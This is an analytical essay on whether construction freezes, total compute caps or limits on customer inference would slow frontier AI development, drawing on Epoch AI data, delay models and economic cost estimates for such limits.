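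Sceptics point out that research agents are easy to protect because they use a small share of a developer's chips. A developer with half as many chips as it had planned could keep every agent by doubling their share from 6 to 12 percent, but it would then have to cut something else. If it took the chips from experiments, progress would still slow, and at an elasticity of 0.5 it would slow a great deal. The developer could protect both agents and experiments only by taking chips that serve its customers.

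A small share also suggests that a little more inference wouldn't help research much, because a developer that expected large gains from more agents would already have moved chips to them from experiments. If leading companies divide their chips well, a share near 9 percent, as in the example with an elasticity of 0.5, suggests that agents' last few hours of work contribute much less than the experiments as a whole.

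This conclusion has limits. Companies may still be adjusting to agents that became useful only months ago, which would explain the rapid growth in spending. Human supervision may also hold down the number of agents worth running. In that case, losing a few agents would slow research only a little, but losing most of them could slow it a lot, because people would have to take back work that agents now do.

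### How quickly a freeze would take effect

A construction freeze would take effect more gradually than the halving in the examples. It stops only growth in the number of chips, so on the first day research would have as much compute as before. Suppose a developer's research compute would otherwise grow 2.6-fold a year, the recent rate for AI computing power as a whole. The table shows how far the developer's compute would fall behind that trend, and how much slower research would be if the number of agents and experiments fell behind by the same proportion.

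| Time since the freeze | Research compute, compared with no freeze | Slowdown with no duplication (λ = 1) | Slowdown with heavy duplication (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21% lower | 21% | 11% |
| 6 months | 38% lower | 38% | 21% |
| 12 months | 62% lower | 62% | 38% |

These slowdowns would compound, because slower research also delays the better agents that would have sped up later research. In other respects they are upper estimates, because they assume that the developer takes no chips from customers, that human researchers don't fill any of the gap, and that data centers would otherwise open on schedule.

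If AI can replace the best human researchers in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, a freeze passed that year would have little time to slow the research leading up to that point, though it could still slow later research. If automation takes until 2029 or 2030, the same freeze would have years to build up its effect and could considerably delay the most advanced research.

A limit on research compute could work sooner than a construction freeze because it would apply to chips that companies already have. Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate in the announcement of their proposal that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", or runaway AI progress, by a year. In their illustrative disclosure, the cap would immediately cut research's share of compute by about three-quarters. A construction freeze would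 take about a year and a half to leave research compute that far below where it would otherwise have been, even if the developer didn't move chips from serving customers to research.

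## Would a limit on inference slow the most capable models?

A total compute cap limits how many chips a developer has, but the developer decides what runs on them. Sceptics argue that developers would protect research by cutting service and outbidding other users of chips. If they are right, customers would notice the cap within weeks, while work on frontier models would continue at nearly its old pace. How long that could last depends on how much computing power developers could shift from serving customers to research, and on what they would lose by doing so.

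### How developers divide their computing power

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly in 2025 between serving customers and research, which here includes training. Research took a larger share in 2024. Based on press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so research took about 60 percent. Lennart Heim, a policy researcher who co-founded Epoch AI, gives roughly the same figure for AI companies in the Scientific American interview *What is the AI compute crunch*. Developers could therefore divert the 40 to 50 percent of their chips that serve customers before they had to slow research.

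OpenAI's researchers got more chips in 2025 even though their share fell. The whole company had about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. A year later it had 1.7 million, and half of that, about 870,000, is more than twice the earlier total. A developer growing that fast can give both customers and researchers more chips each year. Under a cap, one group could get more only if the other got less, so we can't infer from the 2025 split how a developer would divide its chips.

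Developers could also draw on chips they don't yet use. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, but some weren't running yet. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38 percent of them. If they take six months, 12 million were running and the share was 51 percent. Epoch AI judges that the five probably used less than half. Smaller developers and companies running open models use part of the rest. So do recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, and AI models for images, biology and robotics.

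### How much reallocation could achieve

Suppose a developer uses half its chips for research, then raises that share to 80 percent. Its research compute grows by a factor of 1.6. If it also doubles its share of the world's computing power by outbidding other users, the total increase is a factor of 3.2.

These gains can be judged by how long a developer would normally take to increase its computing power by the same factor. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that rate, growing by a factor of m takes 12 × log(m)/log(4) months. The table also shows the time at 2.6-fold yearly growth, the recent rate for AI computing power as a whole.

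| Change | Research compute multiplied by | Equivalent growth at 4-fold a year | Equivalent growth at 2.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research share rises from 50 to 80 percent | 1.6 | 4 months | 6 months |
| Share of the world's compute doubles | 2 | 6 months | 9 months |
| Both | 3.2 | 10 months | 15 months |

A fast-growing developer could therefore keep increasing its research compute at the previous rate for about ten months after a freeze before the cap slowed it. Moving the last 20 percent of its chips from customers to research would add only another two months. A year after those ten months, the developer would have a quarter of the research compute it would have had without the freeze.

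Ten months is probably close to the most the five developers could manage together. If they use 38 percent of the world's AI compute now, doubling that to 77 percent would require displacing most other users. If they already use 51 percent, they can't double it. A single developer could still double its own share by outbidding the other four, but that would only move research from one frontier company to another.

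The stock of outside chips is also shrinking relative to the developers' own. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their chips every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. A freeze that began in 2030 would leave developers far fewer chips to buy from others than one that began in 2027, so it would constrain them sooner after it started.

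Research speed may not rise in proportion to research compute. In one version of the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a company has to quadruple its research compute to double its research speed. By that rule, 3.2 times the compute would make research 1.8 times as fast. The later loss would also be smaller, because a developer with a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had would still work at half the speed.

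Unlike a cap on total compute, a limit only on inference for customers would leave developers with idle chips that they could use for research. OpenAI used half its compute to serve customers in 2025. If it had to halve that amount and moved the freed chips to research, its research share would rise from 50 to 75 percent. That increase equals about three and a half months of growth at the fourfold annual rate, so the rule could speed up the development of frontier models. The AI Futures Project, which wants to slow that development, proposes the opposite rule, which would require companies to use a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 70 percent, to serve outside customers. With OpenAI's 2025 split, that would cut research compute by at least 40 percent.

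*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a company that needs more computing power for safety research and can take it from customers or from the research that improves capabilities. Taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive, which supports the point that a company can reduce service without slowing frontier progress. However, the model starts with a stock of computing power that the company has already committed. A real company that turns customers away may not be able to keep paying for its chips.

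### Customers pay for research

Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion in 2025. Subtracting the $2.7 billion cost of the inference that generated it leaves $1.8 billion, which would cover only 44 percent of the company's research compute. Its total expenses were about $9.7 billion. Investors covered the gap between expenses and revenue, presumably because they expected far more customers later.

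In 2026, customers quickly became a much larger source of research money for Anthropic. Its revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May, according to Fortune (2026). That was about twice its total spending on computing power, which would reach about $6 billion in the second quarter, or $24 billion a year, according to reports cited by Epoch AI. Customers also helped the company get more chips. After its yearly revenue rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

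This makes the sceptics' scenario harder to carry out. A developer that cuts its customers' share from 50 to 20 percent has 60 percent less inference to sell and would need to charge 2.5 times as much to keep its revenue. A shortage would help it raise prices, since customers would bid against one another. Banks and software companies might pay the higher price for coding agents, but most people with a $20 subscription probably wouldn't pay $50.

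Outbidding other users takes even more money. Suppose a developer rents 1 million H100-equivalents at $2 an hour each, which costs $17.5 billion a year. Renting a second million at a 30 percent higher price adds $22.8 billion, for a total of about $40 billion. If 80 percent of the enlarged fleet does research, 400,000 H100-equivalents serve customers, down from 500,000. The developer's customers lose only a fifth of their service because most of the added research capacity comes from the users it outbid. But to keep the same ratio of customer revenue to rental cost, the developer would have to earn about 2.9 times as much from each H100-equivalent that serves customers.

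Competition works against reallocation too. If Anthropic turned away programmers, many would go to OpenAI, which could use their money to rent more chips. Each company might prefer that its competitors cut back on serving customers. But a company that fell behind in research could lose its customers anyway when a competitor released a better model.

A freeze would also relieve developers of a large expense. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, triple the amount for 2025. With no new data centers to fill, a developer's spending could level off, and it could keep its existing chips for less than it now needs to grow. Google and Meta are in an even stronger position. They own most of their chips and have large advertising businesses, so they could move computing power to research whether or not AI customers would pay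 for it.

Investors' reactions would depend mainly on how long they expected the freeze to last. They might finance a year of lower sales if it ended with a better model and a return to growth. A freeze with no end date would limit how much inference a developer could ever sell, and therefore how much its research was worth. Companies sometimes give up income for other goals. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This suggests that short-term revenue isn't an absolute limit on a company's decisions, though it isn't evidence that Anthropic would give up revenue to speed up research.

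I expect a short freeze to cause a partial shift toward research, and a long one to leave OpenAI and Anthropic with a much harder choice.

### What companies cut in the 2026 shortage

A shortage of computing power in the spring of 2026 gave a small preview of what a limit might do. In late March, some of Claude's heaviest users reported reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that they would reach their limits faster at peak hours, and it stopped some outside tools, including the agent program OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Several weeks earlier, the head of its coding product had said the company lowered a default setting for how the model thinks. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video-generation platform, as the number of developers using its coding agent Codex rose to 4 million a week. Scientific American describes all of this as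 signs of pressure on computing power.

Chip prices support the same conclusion. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 percent in 2026, and considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. Both companies were buying computing power from other suppliers while limiting what their users could do with it.

Heim explains that companies limited usage before raising prices because a person who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the company roughly ten times as much but pays the same monthly fee. Limits also let everybody keep some access. Companies can use fewer chips in less visible ways too, by sending simple questions to a smaller model or making that model the default. A frontier developer can therefore reduce service in several ways before it has to refuse anyone.

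This evidence fits the prediction that companies cut service first, but it doesn't show that they protected research. Users post screenshots within hours when a usage limit shrinks, but outsiders rarely hear about a researcher waiting an extra week for chips. Companies could therefore have cut research in March as well without it making the news.

Sora's closure is also ambiguous because Sora and Codex both served customers, so OpenAI may have moved chips from a less valuable product to a more valuable one. The limits on Claude subscriptions fell on people whose heavy use brought in no extra money, so those limits don't show that Anthropic would turn away a bank paying for every token.

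This shortage differed from a cap mainly because the supply of chips was still growing fast. Companies were short of computing power because demand had grown even faster, but they could have given both customers and researchers more than a year earlier. Under a long freeze, they would have to take chips from one group to give more to the other.

The Colossus deal better supports a different part of the argument, that chips can move quickly to the developer that will pay most for them, even from another frontier company. xAI develops frontier models itself, yet it rented the data center to a competitor with more customers. The site holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what xAI had at the end of 2025.

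The disclosures that Dean and Larsen propose would settle much of this question. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. Such figures for March 2026 would have shown whether research compute fell, stayed flat or kept growing while subscribers hit their message limits.

### Inference as a source of capability

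The argument so far has been that inference competes with research. But inference also makes models more capable, both when people use them and when companies train them.

Models do better on hard problems when they reason for longer, so scarce inference can make a given model perform worse for ordinary users. When Anthropic changed its default setting, the same model reasoned less before answering users. But a company can still let a few agents reason for as long as it likes. A cap might therefore worsen the results most people get from a model without lowering the best it can do.

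Training turns some of this benefit into a lasting improvement. In the reinforcement learning described earlier, a model learns from its successful attempts, so it needs fewer tries to reach the same result. It can then move on to harder problems and learn from those in the same way.

Suppose a model solves 20 percent of a set of problems on the first try. If its attempts are independent, at least one in 16 will succeed 97 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.8^16 ≈ 0.97. The company now has correct solutions to nearly all the problems, including many that the model usually gets wrong. Training on those solutions might raise its success on the first try to 40 percent. With another 16 attempts per problem, the model would then solve problems that were too hard before.

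Toby Ord compares this kind of loop to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from Google DeepMind. A neural network suggested moves, a search program looked ahead to find better ones, and training taught the network to suggest those better moves directly. The next search then started from a stronger network. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so the system could check its own results. The loop works less well for tasks where nobody can easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

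Whether a limit on inference would slow this process depends on which computing the limit covers. The attempts run as inference, but they happen inside the company and serve research, so a limit on inference for customers would not affect them. A cap on total compute would make them compete with experiments, training and customers for the same chips. Harder problems would increase that competition because they usually need longer attempts. If each attempt becomes four times as long, the same chips can produce only a quarter as many.

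A training cap could miss these attempts if it counted only the computation that adjusts a model's weights. This is one clear case where adding a cap on total compute could help. A government could get the same benefit by counting the attempts toward the training limit, but it would have to distinguish them from ordinary use.

Separating customer use from training would be difficult, because a developer can train on records of what its model did for customers and whether they accepted the results. The AI Futures Project points out a less obvious route, in which an outside firm could pay to run the developer's model, have it generate and grade attempts at tasks, and sell the results back. The developer's records would show this as customer use, even though the results would help train its next model. The group's best guess is that developers should agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside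 and not to train on customer data.

Developers have another reason to keep their customers, because a company that turned them away would lose information about how its agents fail in real work, as well as money. Losing this information might matter little for mathematics, where a program can generate problems and check answers. It would matter more for tasks like handling an insurance claim, where the best test is whether someone who does the job accepts the result.

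### Better software around a fixed model

Some improvements to AI agents need no new model and very little computing power. A model becomes an agent through the software around it, often called a harness, which gives the model tools, stores notes for it, runs tests on its work and selects what it sees at each step. Engineers can improve the harness, write clearer instructions for a particular job or add a program that catches common errors. Much of this is text files and ordinary code. Sceptics argue that agents would therefore keep getting more capable even if chips and models stayed the same.

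Testing new versions of a harness can take so little inference that no cap anyone has seriously proposed would prevent it. For a rough calculation, suppose a company tests each version on 500 tasks and an agent writes 1 million tokens per task, for a total of 500 million tokens. By Epoch AI's estimates, the GB200 and GB300 chips in existence at the end of 2025 could produce about that many every second, even when running a large open model with very long contexts. A company with 1 percent of those chips could test one version in less than two minutes and a thousand versions in about 28 hours.

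Using the improved software can take much more computing power than developing it. Suppose an agent completes a task half the time and a reliable checker can tell when it has succeeded. Two independent attempts raise the success rate to 75 percent, and four raise it to 94 percent. But four attempts use four times as much inference, so chips that could run 10 million agents making one attempt each could run only 2.5 million making four. A cap would limit how widely companies could use this method, but the best-funded users could still benefit from it.

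The model also limits these gains. Repeated attempts help only if the model succeeds sometimes. Better instructions can tell an agent which steps to take, but the agent must still be able to carry them out. Compilers and automatic tests make code easy to check, whereas checking a legal argument or a business plan may take nearly as much skill as writing it. The easiest improvements probably come first, as they do in other kinds of software.

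I don't know of any measurement of how much a better harness could improve a fixed model over several years. The argument shows that capability wouldn't stop improving on the day of a freeze, but not that a better harness could replace the next two or three generations of models.

A training cap and a total compute cap would leave this work equally free, so it weakens both and is no particular reason to choose one over the other.

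### A model of slower growth in computing power

The most useful estimate of how long AI would be delayed if computing power grew more slowly comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that an AI agent can complete half the time. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled every seven months. They estimated how that trend would change if research compute grew more slowly.

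Their model has two equations. The first connects the time horizon to training:

> Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is the computing power used for training and A measures the quality of the algorithms. If A doubles, the same training run achieves what would previously have taken twice the computing power. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

> dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

E is the computing power spent on experiments. The number λ sets how strongly progress responds to experiments, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If experiments grow at a steady rate, algorithms eventually improve at λ/β times that rate. When training and experiments both grow at a rate g, the result is:

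> growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Here γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to effective training compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.454, so ten times as much compute would make the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The terms in front of g are constant, so halving the growth rate of computing power would also halve that of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their model on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute, so plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line. A fit with the same slope for both families explained about 91 percent of the variation, or 95 percent after a correction for how efficiently each model was trained. The gains seemed to level off slightly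 for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows after about 2028. AI that can do month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for longer tasks and higher reliability because AI reaches them later, after more years of slow growth. If the slight leveling off is real, the delay for week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability increases from two years to seven.

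A freeze would be more abrupt than the slowdown in this forecast, so the formula for steady growth doesn't fit it, but the two original equations can still give a rough answer. The table below uses Whitfill and colleagues' estimates, including that algorithms have been improving about 3.5-fold a year. It also assumes that doubling the experiments doubles the pace of algorithmic progress. In one column, research compute stays fixed from the first day of the freeze. In the last column, developers raise it 3.2-fold at once, as in the earlier example, and then keep it fixed.

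| Time since the freeze | Time horizon without a freeze | Freeze with no reallocation | Freeze with full reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 times as long | 1.4 times (8 months behind) | 3.5 times (no delay) |
| 2 years | 11 times | 1.8 times (18 months behind) | 4.5 times (9 months behind) |
| 3 years | 35 times | 2.0 times (29 months behind) | 5.3 times (19 months behind) |

With full reallocation, the sceptics are right about the first year. Capability advances as it would have without the limit, so customers get less inference than they want without any safety gain from slower frontier models. By the third year, though, frontier models are more than a year and a half behind. Real developers would move chips gradually and probably not all of them, so the true delay on these assumptions would lie between the two columns.

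The weakest assumption concerns labor. The main model includes experiments but no researchers. Adding human researchers changes the result little. If their number keeps growing as before, halving the growth of computing power slows growth in the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. Agents that do research could change the result much more. Whitfill and colleagues state that their model rules out AI accelerating its own progress without more computing power. If agents can largely replace experiments (a high elasticity of substitution), the table greatly overstates the delay.

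Anthropic's recent acceleration gives some reason for caution, because METR doesn't attribute it to faster growth in training compute. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's experiments grew much faster than its training runs, in which case the model could still fit. If they didn't, agents are already adding something that the equations leave out.

### Anthropic's training delay

In late November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast collection of text. Amodei said the company wanted the time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more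 than a few months apart, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates a much smaller effect. In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic can keep running experiments and improving its algorithms, and the new model benefits from that work when pretraining begins in January. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company would spend the time and chips on later stages of training for models it had already pretrained.

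In the model, a developer that stopped one kind of work for six weeks lost less than half a week of progress, because it could do other useful work. This suggests that restricting one use of chips while leaving research free may do little to slow progress. A limit on customers' inference would leave the developer at least as many ways to avoid a slowdown.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will limit one kind of inference as an experiment. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days if the rule were made law. During the wait, researchers would use the previous model.

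Lifland expects even the 14-day wait to have more effect than the pretraining delay, if the company keeps it up. Better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, so making every improved model wait slows each round, and the delays add up. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. These delays are fairly short because researchers still have the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

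These estimates and the earlier ones cover very different measures:

| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before research use, throughout rapid AI progress | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
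| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months to the same milestones | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 percent limit on compute for capabilities research | About a year to an intelligence explosion | Dean and Larsen |
| Slower growth in research compute after about 2028 | 4 years to month-long tasks at 50 percent reliability | Whitfill and colleagues |

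The estimates by Lifland and by Gould and Bostock come from the same underlying model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. In that model, AI can speed up its own development. Whitfill and colleagues leave this out of their model, which helps explain why they estimate much longer delays. None of these studies estimates the effect of a freeze on data centers or a limit on customers' inference.

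Amodei has suggested that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Under the assumptions of the freeze calculation, developers that shifted as many chips as they could would fall a year behind after about two years and four months. If they shifted none, they would fall a year behind in less than a year and a half. Agents that can do research with few experiments would lengthen both periods, perhaps by years.

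## What would limits on inference cost?

A freeze on computing power would start to cost customers money long before it slowed frontier models much. Some AI services would never exist, companies would cancel investment, and scientific and medical advances that rely on AI would come later. These costs overlap because a data center is worth building mainly for the services it will provide, so adding the cancelled investment to the missing services counts much of the same loss twice.

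### Prices and who pays them

Demand for inference already appears to be growing faster than supply. If supply stops growing, the price will rise until buyers cut their purchases to match what is available. How far it rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price goes up by 1 percent. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives a preliminary short-run estimate of just above one. This estimate relies on price differences between suppliers of the same model, so it includes buyers who switch to a cheaper supplier and keep using AI. Total demand probably responds less to price.

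Suppose companies would supply 200 million units of AI output a year at a cost of $1 each, and a cap holds them to 100 million. The table shows the result for two elasticities.

| | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per unit under the cap | $2 | $4 |
| Extra money that users pay to owners of capacity | $100 million | $300 million |
| Net loss to society | $39 million | $100 million |

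The extra money users pay is a transfer to the owners of existing chips, so society as a whole doesn't lose it. The net loss is the value of the missing output minus the $100 million it would have cost to produce. In both columns, the transfer is more than twice the net loss. Users bear both, so a cap could feel very expensive to them while doing moderate damage to the economy.

Chip rental prices rose during the 2026 shortage. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of renting an H100 for a year rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, when most observers had expected newer chips to push it down. Chip owners could choose their customers and demand longer contracts and larger prepayments. Large AI developers renewed their old contracts, so those chips never became available to smaller buyers. SemiAnalysis helps arrange such rentals and has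 an interest in a busy market, but other sources also report increases. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) put the increase for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips at 48 percent in two months. IntuitionLabs found that Amazon's rate for reserved H100s later rose from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October.

Small buyers would probably drop out first. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) ranks users by how strongly they react to prices. Independent developers and small teams react most, followed by people who use chatbots and then by companies that have built AI into their software. Demand from driverless cars, industrial robots and medical diagnosis reacts least, because they can't run without continuous inference. As these uses grow, the same shortfall in supply raises prices more.

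Stefan Bauschard, in *The Case for Building Data Centers in Your Community*, uses the same economics to argue politically against limits. He expects that under limits the Pentagon, the big cloud companies and the largest banks would outbid small businesses, regional hospitals and school districts. He compares a moratorium to a limit on power plants in 1925, which he says would have left electricity to the wealthy and prevented the electrification of rural America.

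A hospital could fit either account. It might keep paying for AI diagnosis at almost any price, but it would have to take the money from something else. A use can also be valuable but disappear because the user is poor. A tutoring agent might change a student's life, but if the family can pay only $10 a month, its market value is only $10 a month. The net losses in the table are therefore too low if the people who drop out have little money. Poor users would mostly lose agents, since ordinary chat needs so little computing power that they would probably keep some access to it.

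### What the last unit of inference is worth

The average benefit of AI is a poor guide to the cost of a modest cap, because a shortage removes the least valuable uses first. The best evidence on those uses comes from programmers, because they rely on AI more than almost any other profession and leave detailed records of their work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests (proposed code changes), and the average rose from 21 per developer per month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Only part of that rise came from AI. The paper's main estimate of AI's effect is a 1.46-fold increase, based on comparing each developer before and after adopting AI and removing changes that affected the whole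 company.

Spending on AI rose much faster. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the monthly cost of model output from the company's main coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests rose about 1.7-fold. Even if AI caused the whole increase, the extra $814 paid for roughly 18 more pull requests, or $45 each. The average in July was less than $2 per pull request, so the later spending bought far less per dollar.

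Still, $45 is cheap compared with a developer's time. If a developer costs the company $15,000 a month (an assumed figure), each pull request cost about $700 before the push to use AI. On that comparison, the company would have kept buying inference even at several times the price.

But there are good reasons to doubt that every extra pull request was worth $700. The heaviest users produced about three times as many as before, while light users gained nothing. The company set no limit on tokens, so developers had no financial reason to skip a session that was unlikely to help. People also couldn't keep up with the new code, as the load on each reviewer doubled and the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. Developers reversed changes at the same rate as before, which suggests that the code wasn't obviously worse, but He and colleagues didn't measure how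 much it accomplished.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined later stages of the process from writing code to releasing a product. It compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with similar developers a year earlier who had not adopted AI tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of these tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

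| Measure of output | Increase after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180 percent |
| Projects worked on | 50 percent |
| Software releases | 30 percent |

The gains shrink because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide when a product is ready. Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between AI output and human effort. In the production function used earlier for AI research, with equal weights on code and human effort, ten times as much code then raises finished output by only 26 percent. Halving the code after that lowers finished output by about 0.2 percent. (The equal weights are an assumption, and real software passes through several such stages.)

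Consumers haven't gained much either. The number of new apps has grown in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't. A larger share of new apps fail to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which probably accounts for much of the value.

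The two studies suggest that a mild cap would remove a lot of code but relatively little finished software. A severe cap would affect the heavy users whose output tripled, and each further cut would lose more value than the one before. This result may also become outdated. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that received an AI review had already risen from about 19 to 84 percent. If agents take over the remaining human steps, additional inference will lead to finished products much more directly, and each additional unit of inference will be worth more.

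Under a cap, the rental price of chips would give a running estimate of what an hour of computing is worth, because nobody pays more for an hour than it is worth to them. Suppose a freeze keeps 20 million H100-equivalents, as many as manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, out of service for a year. That removes 175 billion hours of computing. If each hour would have cost $2 to provide and the missing hours were worth $4 on average, the net loss would be $350 billion, or a little over 1 percent of US GDP. The loss would be $88 billion if the hours were worth $2.50 on average, and $1.4 trillion if they were worth $10. Users around the world would share this loss, so only part of it would fall on Americans.

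### Investment and growth

Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates that AI data centers and their equipment accounted for about 0.8 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. All computing infrastructure came to about 1.5 percent, up from an average of 0.7 percent between 2015 and 2022. Epoch AI calculates the AI share by adding up data center construction, networking equipment, and business spending on computers above the earlier trend. Klein (2026), in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, reports that five big cloud companies invested about $150 billion that quarter, or roughly 2 percent of GDP, but their budgets also cover foreign sites and equipment unrelated to AI.

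This spending has helped the American economy grow quickly. GDP rose at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) lists AI construction and software among the reasons for the strong revised figure. AI's share of the growth depends on the accounting. The economist James Knightley found that technology investment in the broadest sense made up half of US growth in the year to the second quarter, before he subtracted imports. Subtracting them makes a big difference because GDP counts only domestic production and many of the chips come from abroad. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, shows imports cancelling much of the gain in some quarters. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) likewise calls the net contribution more modest than the investment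 itself.

If a freeze stopped all AI investment and half of it would have gone to imports, demand for American output would fall at first by about 0.4 percent of GDP. That loss would be noticeable but wouldn't cause a deep recession by itself. The effect on the stock market could be larger. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker 2026) attributes much of the recent growth in consumer spending to rising share prices. A freeze would hurt Nvidia and other suppliers, though it would make existing data centers more valuable. GDP figures would also leave out some of the damage. Epoch AI calculates that official statistics miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States and so have understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points.

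Other investment would partly fill the gap. Baker reports that businesses in some regions can't find construction workers and that building outside the data center industry has been falling since the start of 2025. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, says data centers crowded out home building, which shrank at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter. Electricians who lost work on a data center could wire houses instead. Half-finished data centers and factories designed to make AI chips are harder to reuse.

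The larger question is how much growth AI would bring later. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model for exploring this, and it works as a loop:

1. Society invests in chips and in research on better hardware and software, which increases the computing power available for AI.
2. Some of that power trains more capable models, so AI can do more kinds of work. The rest runs them, so more digital workers are available for each kind.
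3. The additional work raises output, and society invests part of the gain in more chips and research.

A cap on total compute would weaken the loop in the first step, and the loss would compound because less output leaves less to reinvest. A limit on inference alone would act in the second step, by reducing the number of digital workers. GATE's results depend on assumptions that users choose, including how badly the economy needs the tasks that AI can't yet do. The model also simplifies heavily by treating the list of tasks in the economy as fixed and ignoring both shortages of training data and productivity growth that doesn't come from AI.

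So far the official statistics don't show such a loop. Soto and colleagues compared industries that are more and less exposed to AI and found that their productivity trends had stayed fairly steady. Individual workers gain when they use AI, but by July those gains weren't visible in economy-wide figures. Past technologies such as electricity and computers also took years to affect productivity figures. A cap would therefore have reduced output fairly little up to now, and the case that it would reduce output a lot depends on growth that hasn't happened yet.

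### Weighing the cost against the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones offers a way to compare lost output with a lower chance of catastrophe. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they write safety rules. By that standard, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head. Jones also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of the population.

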